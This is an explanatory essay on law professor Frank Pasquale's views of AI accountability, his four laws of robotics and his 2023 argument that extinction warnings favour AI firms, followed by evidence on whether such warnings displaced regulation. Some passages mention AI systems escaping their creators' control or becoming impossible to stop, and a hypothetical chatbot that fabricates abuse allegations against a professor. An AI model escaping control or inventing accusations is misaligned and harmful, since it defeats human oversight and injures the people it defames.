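# Frank Pasquale on AI extinction warnings and corporate accountability

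## Pasquale's view of AI accountability before 2023

Frank Pasquale is an American law professor at Cornell who studies the power of companies that collect data and build artificial intelligence. He wrote *The Black Box Society* (2015) and *New Laws of Robotics* (2020). When warnings that AI could cause human extinction reached governments in 2023, he argued that inflated claims about the technology encourage deference to the companies that build it. That argument grew out of a view of responsibility he had developed earlier, mostly in writing about banks, search engines, hospitals and schools.

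An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Many people who see such a risk in AI are thinking of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Some of them are longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Pasquale is mainly concerned with accountability, a legal or political arrangement under which an identifiable person or firm must explain its conduct and bear the consequences.

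### The question behind *The Black Box Society*

In a 2020 interview for the magazine Commonweal, Pasquale told the poet and law professor Lawrence Joseph that the question "How did they get away with it?" had driven his first book. "They" were the giant finance and technology companies, which he thought had done a great deal of damage with very little accountability. He started the book around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. He told the podcast Money on the Left he was struck that firms could carry massive liabilities that nobody seemed able to estimate, partly because derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) let them hide how much they owed.

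The black box of the title has two meanings. One is a flight recorder, which records what happens on a plane, much as companies and governments increasingly record what people do. The other is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not, such as credit scoring. Pasquale preferred the image of a one-way mirror. Firms watch their customers, while trade secrecy keeps the customers from seeing what the firms do with the data.

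Pasquale argued that secrecy makes it hard to demand an explanation, and that claims of scientific objectivity make it harder. He gave the example of Hurricane Katrina, after which some members of Congress proposed that late bill payments by people living near New Orleans should not lower their credit scores. In his telling, the credit bureaus objected that scoring was an objective science with no room for morals. Pasquale thought that scoring involved moral choices throughout, beginning with the choice of what to count. He admitted that it took him some years after publication to accept that such algorithms should be public.

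### Four laws for the people who build machines

Readers' reactions persuaded Pasquale that criticism of the industry was not enough and that he should also describe a future worth wanting. He borrowed his format from Isaac Asimov, whose 1942 story "Runaround" contains three laws for robots: do not harm humans, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order of priority. Pasquale's complaint was that Asimov's scheme leaves out institutions. Somebody has to program the laws into the machines, and somebody has to enforce them. In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from the 2020 book, Pasquale therefore addresses his rules to the people who build robots:

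1. Robots and AI systems should complement professionals, not replace them.
2. They should not counterfeit humanity.
3. They should not intensify zero-sum arms races, in which one side gains only what another loses.
4. They must always indicate who created them, who controls them and who owns them.

These are broad principles, and Pasquale expected regulators with technical expertise to fill in the detail. He argued at a book talk that governments could reach his goals by keeping or adjusting existing rules of contract, professional licensing and tort (the law of civil wrongs), according to Brooklyn Law School's *In New Book, Professor Frank Pasquale sets the New Laws of Robotics* (2020).

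Pasquale's case for AI that complements professionals is partly about power. A robot doctor takes immense amounts of data and money to build, he told Joseph, so a few technology firms would gain an outsized say over medicine. Tools that assist doctors leave room for more developers and leave doctors able to challenge the tools. His case is also about the people professionals serve. In *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity* (2021), a Brooklyn Law School interview with the philosopher Evan Selinger, Pasquale imagined a robot rolling into a hospital waiting area to announce that a patient has a 95% likelihood of dying within ten days and to ask whether the family would like to discuss ending treatment. He thought the prediction could be very useful to the medical staff, but he objected to leaving the family alone with it. He did not have the same objection to automating mining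 and cleaning, since dirt and coal have no feelings.

Pasquale based the ban on counterfeiting on an analogy with money. Enough fake currency in circulation makes real currency lose value, and he expected human relationships to suffer in the same way if machines could freely mimic people's emotions, speech and appearance. He also thought the imitation gave an unfair advantage to whoever runs it. The book's Spanish edition, *Las nuevas leyes de la robótica* (2024), discusses a Google assistant that makes telephone calls and inserts "um" and "uh" into its sentences, which makes a very large company sound like an unsure human caller.

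Military AI is the obvious example of an arms race. Pasquale told Onians (2019), in *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI*, a report for Agence France-Presse, that investment in military AI should bring some advantage that enemies will not immediately cancel out. He also saw arms races in lending and finance, where borrowers reveal more and more about themselves to get ahead of other borrowers, and trading firms pay to be milliseconds faster than their rivals, even though a regulator could simply treat orders that arrive in the same millisecond as tied. Of his laws, the one against arms races has the weakest means of enforcement. An academic review of the book, also titled *New laws of robotics*, calls the chapter on war its least worked-out, because armies have pursued autonomous weapons for decades and will stop only if someone convinces them that such weapons harm their own short-term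 interests.

### Why a person must answer for every machine

Pasquale's fourth law requires every AI system to name a human controller. Together with the ban on counterfeiting, it means that a person who meets a bot online should know that it is a bot and be able to find out whose it is. Pasquale also concluded from the law that no system may be without a human controller. "In my vision of the future, we never get truly autonomous ..." he told Joseph, because some persons must be responsible for each system and able to check any action it may take.

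That last condition matters most, because a company can easily put its name on a machine that it cannot stop, which would satisfy the labelling rule but defeat its purpose. The reverse problem occurs when the law blames people who have lost control to a machine. The review of the book gives an example from medicine, where doctors can lose control of decisions to diagnostic software but still bear the legal risk.

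Pasquale wrote that some robots may escape their creators, but that some person or entity should still be responsible for them. He hoped that a designated responsible party would help to "squelch such projects", which he thought could be as dangerous as the unregulated bioengineering of viruses. For systems that drift from their original programming as they interact with people and other machines, he would require the original creator to build in constraints that record what influences the system and prevent bad outcomes. If someone else hacked or disabled the constraints, responsibility for the robot's wrongdoing would pass to that person.

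A hypothetical case illustrates the consequences of these rules. A user asks a chatbot for examples of academics accused of abuse. The chatbot names a real professor, describes an incident that never happened and cites a newspaper article that does not exist. The user passes the story on, and a university withdraws its job offer to the professor.

Under the fourth law, the professor could find out which company created the chatbot, which company runs it and who owns it. None of them could argue that the chatbot had acted on its own. The creator should also have records that help show how the accusation arose. The exception for hackers would not shift the blame to the user, who asked a question and did not disable anything, although the user might be separately responsible for spreading the story.

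Under the other laws, more people could be accountable. If a newspaper had used the chatbot in place of a reporter and printed the result, the newspaper would have to explain why no editor checked it. If the chatbot had posed as a human witness, whoever designed it to do so would have broken the rule against counterfeiting. The rule on arms races has little bearing on the false statement itself, but it would matter more if professors had to pay for their own bots to find and rebut other bots' statements about them.

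This gives the professor someone to sue, but a court would still have to decide whether the company was at fault under defamation law. If one firm trained the model and another ran the service, the court would also have to divide the blame between them, and the fourth law contains no formula for that.

### "Mind children" and the ownership of robots

Pasquale expected resistance from some researchers who pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He told Joseph that they think of AIs as "mind children" that will eventually become as competent and free as human offspring. On this view, engineers should not have to answer for what their robots do, just as parents do not answer for their children's crimes.

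Pasquale replied that a simulation of human will is very different from the real thing, and he used punishment to explain why. A court could switch an AI off or take away the assets it controls. Its programmers could make it subtract a thousand points from the value of any future action that resembles the offence. But the AI would feel no regret, remorse or pain, which Pasquale believed only a being with a body can have. On his account, an AI cannot bear consequences in the sense that accountability requires, and a legal system that treated the machine as the offender would leave the victim with nobody to hold to account. When a system gets out of control, the useful questions are who built it without a reliable check and who chose to run it.

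Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, reject the premise. Lincoln Cannon, replying to the interview in *What Robots Can Do* (2020), recognised that the fourth law would prohibit autonomous AI. He called Pasquale's distinction between simulated and real intelligence simply incorrect.

Pasquale also made an argument that does not depend on what machines can feel. He said on Money on the Left that even without any philosophical commitment to humanism, he would ask who would own the robots. If bots on Twitter had a right to free speech that governments could not regulate, a very small group of people would probably own most of them, much as a small group owns most Bitcoin. He saw a resemblance between robot rights and the rights that American corporations had won in *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision on political spending.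 Pasquale was describing robots that companies make and sell. A believer in machine minds could reply that a being with real interests should have no owner, but that reply applies to machines that may exist one day.

### Calculation, posthuman futures and loss of control

The quarrel over mind children rests on a disagreement about human thought. Pasquale objected to the view that a person is a machine for collecting pleasure and avoiding pain, "a Pac-Man incarnate," as he put it to Joseph. He called this view, which he traced to classical English utilitarianism, shallow and compromised. It makes a computer that calculates better look like an improved person. People often face the future by telling themselves a story about who they are and imagining how it might continue, and he did not think a sum of costs and benefits could capture this. His objection also has a practical side, because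 whether a robot nurse improves on a human one depends on what counts as improvement, and he wanted people and their institutions to decide that.

Pasquale was just as doubtful about calculations that reach far into the future. He told Selinger that a cost-benefit analysis of data collection would have to estimate the harm from data breaches in 2050, and that by then "we've already lost the thread". An ordinary moral judgement that a practice is creepy seemed to him at least as well grounded as such an estimate. He was talking about privacy, not longtermism, but the remark shows how little he trusted long-range numbers. On Money on the Left, he also complained that professional futurists dwell on a "far flung speculative future", and said a more democratic economy would produce richer and more varied ideas of what society should become.

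The chapters of *New Laws of Robotics* deal with medicine, education, the media, machines that judge people, war and political economy, and none has superintelligence or extinction as its main subject. Pasquale does warn in the introduction that a race to replicate humans could easily become a prelude to replacing them, and that a society devoted to such replacement would be mistaking the abolition of humanity for its advance. According to the philosopher Don Howard's teaching slides, *Frank Pasquale. New Laws of Robotics* (2021), Pasquale argues in the last chapter that their social, cultural and historical setting makes humans different in kind "even from hypothetical superintelligent robots". Howard objected that any two people also have different settings, and that the difference does not settle what standing robots should have or what roles people should give them. A difference in kind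 also does not make a machine safe, since a system could lack everything Pasquale valued in human beings and still be impossible to stop.

In February 2023, Alloatti (2023), in *Human vs Artificial*, asked Pasquale whether something like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, might actually happen. "I think it's an actual option," he said. He said that robot dogs had begun as toys and were turning into machines for subduing people, so anyone within three feet of such a device should be able to turn it off immediately and intuitively. He also recalled a firm that lost about $450 million because it could not stop its own trading bot fast enough. He predicted that more AI would get out of control because its users value speed so highly.

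## The 2023 extinction warnings and Pasquale's response

In March 2023, a month after Pasquale gave that interview, AI researchers and technology executives began signing the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter usually called the pause letter. The institute is a think tank that tries to prevent large-scale harm from powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. Their longer-term demands included new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, public money for safety research and "liability for AI-caused harm".

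More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the end of the month, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter with advice from Bengio and Russell, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

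On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no policy. The center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared the concern. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people signed. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced systems.

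### What other critics had already argued

Some of the earliest objections came from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose well-known paper on the harms of large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), was cited in the institute's pause letter. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attributed the harms to the people and corporations who deploy automated systems, and said regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell added that the letter's narrative benefited the institute's supporters.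 The Musk Foundation was a major donor, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the extinction statement on the day it appeared. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they argued that a "rogue human" using AI would be able to do great harm long before a rogue AI could. They said that the industry leaders who had signed should shut down their data centres at once if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If the leaders thought the danger was further off, more urgent harms deserved priority. They also worried that the rules these leaders wanted for future rogue systems would strengthen the leaders' own position. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, had supported a halt to training by signing the pause letter two months earlier, but he still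 objected to putting extinction first.

Before Pasquale published his essay, others had argued that extinction talk exaggerates what AI can do, neglects present harms and benefits the industry. Pasquale added an account of the industry's legal troubles and of how exaggeration might help it escape them.

### The essay on *The Revolt Against Humanity*

Pasquale wrote the essay for the November 2023 issue of Commonweal, which had asked him, two theologians and a philosopher to discuss Adam Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity*. Kirsch describes two groups who would welcome the end of humanity's reign. Some radical environmentalists think the earth would be better off without people, and transhumanists expect AI to replace our frail brains and carry human reason to the far reaches of the universe. The editors were asking about people who look forward to a posthuman future, not about the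 signatories of the extinction statement, who feared one.

In Commonweal, Pasquale answers the environmentalists briefly, arguing that the failure to stop global warming is political and that skilful politicians can still change minds. He finds transhumanism harder to answer because computers offer advantages that people cannot easily refuse. A law firm cannot ignore ChatGPT, and armies feel pressed to invest in AI because vendors promise that it will upset the balance of power. People who use these systems also supply data that improves them, which makes them harder for everyone else to avoid. Pasquale compares this "mandatory adoption" to the history of the telephone, since doing without a flip phone in the 2000s was much easier than doing without a smartphone is now.

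Kirsch had called for a renewed defence of the human. Pasquale suggests that deflating the reputation of AI might work just as well. The old idea of a Great Chain of Being put humans above animals, plants and rocks. Pasquale jokes that the technology industry is offering a "Great Chain of Bing", named after Microsoft's search engine, with the computer above the coder and the coder above everyone else. He counters with a list of the industry's embarrassments: Microsoft's irritating animated assistant Clippy, researchers' discovery of a way to beat the best program at the board game Go, and the repeated crashes of self-driving cars in San Francisco.

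Clippy doesn't show what a very different program might do. The Go result is more informative because it reveals a serious weakness in a system that had seemed unbeatable. But an unreliable system can still be dangerous, especially if an army uses it. An argument that relies on AI's failures also needs regular updating, and AI has improved greatly since 2023.

The essay then turns to the law, where Pasquale is on his own ground. He describes three kinds of claim that AI companies were facing:

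- **Defamation.** The legal scholar Eugene Volokh had warned of "large libel models", and a chatbot had recently fabricated abuse allegations against a real professor.
- **Copyright.** Artists were protesting against the wholesale use of their work. Pasquale asks why a company should escape liability if its system draws on existing art and produces something substantially similar.
- **Privacy.** Lawyers wanted to know whether the training data contained personal emails or posts from locked accounts, and who had consented to that.

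Pasquale does not think a company can settle such matters with better engineering or a compliance checklist. Governments around the world were deciding how much lawbreaking and social harm to tolerate from AI, and the technology's rapid development depended on their decisions.

Pasquale writes that "this is the social context" for the sudden rise in claims about sentient chatbots and existential risk. While the big technology companies' lobbyists and lawyers seek favourable legal treatment, their "propagandists" try to persuade the public that AI is as fundamental a revolution as fossil fuels or electricity. He recommends healthy doubt, because "credulity leads to deference, and deference to inadequate regulation".

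Pasquale does not explain how one step leads to the next, but an example can show how it might. Suppose a privacy regulator learns that a company has trained a chatbot on private emails. If she sees the company as the seller of a text-generating product, the case is routine. She establishes whose emails they were, asks whether anyone consented and sets a penalty. If she believes the company is building the successor to electricity, or a mind that could end the human species, she may hesitate to restrict it. She may also conclude that only the company's engineers understand the technology well enough to write the rules. She would then treat the company more gently, even though the case has nothing to do with extinction.

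Pasquale wanted governments to apply ordinary legal duties to AI companies. He pointed to Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had noted the same problem and proposed solutions, and to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that had drawn up an agenda for regulating generative AI. He thought that the European Union's laws on data protection, digital markets and digital services might also have serious consequences for firms, even if they tried to blame an "experimental" AI for what it did. The same principle underlies his fourth law of robotics, which requires a human controller to answer for every machine. He also expected enforcement to reduce the hype, because a firm that has to meet rules on transparency and nondiscrimination looks less like the agent of human evolution.

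### Sam Altman's "merge"

Pasquale's main example of a self-serving prophecy is an earlier blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about "the merge" of humans and machines. Altman reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merge between 2025 and 2075. He thought it had already begun, because AI systems influence people, people improve the systems, and the improved systems help to design better chips. He wrote that this "probably cannot be stopped", because scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them.

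Pasquale asks whether this is a story of progress or of domination. If executives, lawyers and hospital managers all assume they must coordinate their work through large language models, they give information and power to a technology firm, which can then decide how their industries develop. Altman runs such a firm, so the belief that the merge is inevitable serves his commercial interests. The belief can also be partly self-fulfilling, because a hospital that expects every other hospital to adopt a system has a reason to adopt it early, and its data then make the system harder for the others to refuse.

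Pasquale had made a related point in 2020, when he told Joseph that AI had "an enduring glamour" as the next step on an evolutionary path. He offered the reassurance that people still make the small decisions on which such a future depends, such as whether to license robots as nurses. In the 2023 essay, he likewise writes that other directions for technology open up once people doubt that the merge is inevitable.

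This criticism does not carry over easily to the pause letter, whose signatories also denied that AI development was unstoppable. They pointed out that society had halted other technologies, such as human cloning and eugenics, and wrote that decisions about such powerful systems must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". Altman himself signed the extinction statement, and such a warning makes sense only if people can do something about the danger. Predicting a merger and warning of extinction may both make an AI company seem more important, but only the merger prediction implies that government resistance is useless.

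### How much of this is a criticism of longtermism?

Pasquale mentions neither longtermism nor the two 2023 documents in the essay. The philosopher Alice Crary does attack longtermism, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, but her argument is quite different from his. Longtermists, as she describes them, believe that every additional person with a good enough life makes the world better. Since trillions of people might live in the future, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction seems to outweigh almost anything one could do for people alive today. Crary rejects such abstract calculations, which she thinks miss injustices that have a particular history. She also objects that they lead longtermists to rank climate change below AI on the grounds that some humans would probably survive a hotter planet.

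Pasquale makes none of these arguments in the essay, though his earlier remarks about the futility of estimating harms in 2050 suggest he would have some sympathy with them. The movements he and Crary criticise do overlap, and she notes that some prominent longtermists favour biological enhancement to produce a transhuman species better equipped to survive. But a person can fear extinction without being a longtermist or a transhumanist. Most people would object to the death of everyone now alive, whatever they thought about the trillions who might come later. Criticising people who would welcome humanity's replacement also does not answer those who dread it, such as the signatories of the pause letter, who asked whether we should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In *New Laws of Robotics*, Pasquale had himself warned against replacing humans.

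Pasquale does not appear to have replied to either document elsewhere. The closest text is a joint statement from April 2023, which he wrote with three other members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a body that advises the US president. In *Member Perspective*, Haven, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2023) called for a national strategy that puts civil and human rights before corporate concerns. They wanted Congress to pass a basic data privacy law first, then create public-interest audits with ways for people to obtain redress. They also asked the committee to examine the use of AI in criminal justice and the algorithms used to hire, monitor and fire workers. They did not mention extinction or the pause letter, although the letter was a month old.

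In its first annual report, NAIAC (2023) included existential risks among the matters that researchers should study. NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023) warned that arguments about existential risks should not detract from dealing with existing risks. Pasquale was a member of the committee, but its collective texts are weak evidence of his own views.

In his 2023 writing, Pasquale does not say how likely he thinks extinction is, why an advanced system would or would not escape control, or whether a six-month pause was a good idea. The essay also does not show that he had stopped worrying about machines that nobody can switch off, a danger he had described as real only months earlier.

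### What a commercial motive can show

Pasquale's account of what AI companies stand to gain from extinction warnings is not evidence about whether AI could cause extinction. A company that sells flood barriers has a motive to predict floods, but its predictions may still be correct.

The commercial motive also fails to explain many of the signatures. Of the first 50 signatories on the Center for AI Safety's page, 21 are listed as employees or heads of technology companies. Most of the rest are academics, and some have no obvious connection with the industry, such as the climate scientist Alan Robock, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations. A job title does not reveal shares or consulting fees, and a professor can pick up an exaggerated idea from a company without being paid to repeat it. Still, OpenAI's commercial interests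 are not enough reason to dismiss these people's warning.

The timing is also inconclusive. Pasquale is right that talk of existential risk grew alongside the companies' legal troubles. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could explain both, since it gave lawyers a product to sue over and researchers a reason to think that AI was advancing faster than they had expected.

Pasquale's argument is more convincing as advice about testimony. Courts and regulators regularly hear from interested parties, and they should look for confirmation from someone with less to gain, without assuming that these parties are lying. Warnings from company heads call for particular care because they resemble confessions. We tend to believe people who say something damaging about themselves, and an executive who says that his product might kill everyone seems to be doing that. If investors also take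 the warning as a sign of how powerful the product is, it hurts him much less than it appears to. A regulator who remembers this can take the warning seriously and still fine the company for misusing private emails.

The same caution should apply to companies that dismiss the danger, since they also have products to sell. A government that discounts the claims of every interested party still has to examine the technical evidence, which Pasquale does not discuss.

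His essay makes three claims that need different kinds of support: that people overstate the risk, that talk about the risk serves AI firms, and that this talk weakens regulation. Any of them could be true without the others. For example, talk about a real danger might still help companies win lenient treatment, and a parliament might pass strict laws because it fears a danger that doesn't exist.

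Pasquale's case is strongest on how firms benefit, where he can point to the lawsuits they faced and the commercial value of seeming inevitable. He supports the claim of exaggeration only indirectly, through examples of AI failing at ordinary tasks. He offers a plausible mechanism for the effect on regulation but no case of a regulator who backed down. The officials he mentions were instead taking action, with Khan proposing solutions and the European Union and Japan already investigating generative AI.

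The pause letter also fits poorly with the claim that credulity about AI's power leads to deference to the companies. Its signatories demanded a moratorium, new regulators and legal liability because they believed that AI might become extraordinarily powerful. Six months later, in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Wozniak called for a policy framework that "holds human beings responsible", which is close to what Pasquale had been asking for since 2020. Another signatory, the psychologist Gary Marcus, complained on the same occasion that no new laws had passed. Deference to the companies could explain that delay, but so could lobbying or the usual slowness of legislatures.

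## Whether extinction warnings displaced regulation of present harms

Pasquale gave no example of a regulator who went easy on an AI company because of inflated claims. In 2023, other critics argued more broadly that attention to extinction risk was reducing attention to, or regulation of, present harms and corporate power. Some official advisers shared this worry. In October 2023, NAIAC warned against neglecting existing risks and added that arguments about existential risk should not "crowd out" discussion of AI's benefits either.

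The committee warned of a possibility and gave no example of it. There is also no good reason to attribute the warning to Pasquale, because the committee issued it without a list of members and he is not on the list it published the following May.

To say that extinction warnings displaced regulation of present harms is to claim that they caused people to do less about those harms than they otherwise would have. No one can observe what would have happened without the warnings, so the evidence has to be indirect. It could include the public becoming less worried about present harms, funders moving their money, officials turning to other subjects, or legislators dropping or delaying binding rules. Binding rules matter most to people harmed by AI systems, but they are the hardest evidence to interpret because legislators drop rules for many reasons.

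In *AI Safety* (2024), NAIAC's members urged the new US AI Safety Institute to define safety broadly, so that it would include discrimination by simple automated systems as well as help with biological weapons. They reported that 86% of evaluations of generative AI tested what a system could do, not how people interacted with it or how it affected society. That is a serious gap, but extinction warnings may not have caused it. Developers have commercial reasons to measure what their products can do, and such tests are easier to run than studies of how a chatbot affects a school. The committee also put AI safety research at only 2% of all AI research, which makes it less likely that the field is crowding out others.

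### Attention and money after the warnings

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relied on a late-2023 review of five kinds of evidence. The reviewer, who worked in AI governance and stood closer to those who fear extinction than to their critics, considered each kind weak on its own.

Government policy mostly suggests that extinction warnings did not displace regulation of present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, however, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other national and international bodies were better placed to handle bias and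 misinformation.

Funding for critics of the industry held up. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. That was almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so any loss of interest might have shown up only later.

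The reviewer also modelled Google searches from January 2022 onwards for fourteen topics, critics and organisations concerned with present harms. For ten of the fourteen, interest in existential risk had no clear effect. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk, while searches for copyright fell by the same amount. Copyright was among the legal problems Pasquale had in mind, but people look it up for many reasons unrelated to AI. The reviewer also assumed that no hidden factor was driving both kinds of search, and admitted that this was unrealistic.

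Prominent critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster during the wave of extinction coverage. The warnings may have helped these critics, since reporters needed someone who disagreed with them. The last comparison, with environmentalism, was inconclusive. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and nobody knows whether governments would have done more to reduce it if climate change had never become a cause.

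### Public concern and official deference

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe reduce public concern about present harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

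The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The second experiment provided weak evidence of displacement. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The researchers asked again in the third and largest experiment and found no such drop.

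This is good evidence against the idea that one fear simply drives out another, but it tells us less about the effects of years of repeated coverage. Survey participants can also rate every danger highly, whereas a legislature has limited time to address them. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

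Extinction warnings may not even have much effect on the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for foundations and a campaign agency, concluded that such warnings had not mobilised people in a lasting way, but that people became more concerned when they heard about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

Pasquale's argument, however, is about officials who believe inflated claims, defer to AI companies and then regulate them too lightly. An official responsible for regulating biased hiring software can decide that only the vendor's engineers understand it, even while the public still worries about it. In September 2026, 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That same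 month, the US government accepted voluntary promises from those companies. A more direct test of Pasquale's argument would give regulators the same case of lawbreaking, tell only some of them that the company was building a superintelligence, and compare the penalties they chose.

### The dispute over distraction

Swoboda and colleagues set out the case for displacement as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

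- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws for future AI.

The second premise is that, if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly every step of the argument. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than extinction warnings. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. A company that deliberately frightened politicians might end up more heavily regulated. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the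 largest models.

They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", but accept there may be some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, which might do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

Much of their evidence comes from the 2023 review, so their conclusion is not independent of it. One of them, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They also ask critics to prove more than necessary, since displacement does not require all four effects. It would occur if politicians neglected hiring software because they were writing strict rules for future systems.

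James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that AI companies use warnings to turn questions about their own accountability into puzzles about imaginary machines, which lets them pose as humanity's reluctant guardians. Meanwhile, he writes, software already directs the movements of Amazon warehouse workers and monitors their bathroom breaks.

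His best evidence concerns the strength of legal duties. Biden's executive order mentioned discrimination and labour, but its strongest obligations fell on developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the government. Britain set up a task force, now part of its AI Security Institute, to focus on extreme risks. O'Sullivan also describes how effective altruists, who try to calculate how to do the most good, funded AI safety research and encouraged supporters to take government jobs.

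This is a good reply to anyone who cites the breadth of Biden's order, because a long list of concerns does little for workers if the firm obligations lie elsewhere. O'Sullivan shows where governments put their effort, but he doesn't show that they took it away from present harms. Better evidence would be a labour inspectorate that lost staff to a task force on advanced AI, or sponsors who abandoned a bill on workplace surveillance for one on superintelligence, but he offers no such case.

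### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act is a useful test because it has rules for both present harms and large-scale risks, and legislators have since changed its timetable. Its duties for high-risk systems cover AI in employment, education, credit assessment and policing, where many of the harms that worry Pasquale occur. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, with rules on large-scale risks from the most capable ones.

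The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The main high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment came into force that postponed them to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported. Makers of products that contain high-risk AI, such as medical devices and machinery, have until August 2028.

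The rules for hiring software were delayed while those for the most powerful models arrived on time, as we would expect if extinction warnings had displaced regulation of present harms. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), however, legislators blame the delay on late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI.

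Late standards are only part of the explanation, though. The European Commission has never requested standards for general-purpose models and gave their developers a code of practice instead. Legislators might have tried something similar for high-risk systems, although a code is easier to write for a few large developers than for every bank, school and police force.

Pressure to help business, a motive unrelated to extinction, probably made the delay more attractive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that talk of "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness" surrounded the amendment. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and finds the changes more cosmetic than real. Legislators also weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, citing the burden on smaller firms.

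Legislators also remained interested in present harms. In the same amendment, they banned the sale of AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, also covers systems that could foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties only after it confirmed that standards were ready, but the Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

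### A voluntary accord in Washington

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to prevent their AI from hacking into other systems. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the result as continued self-regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

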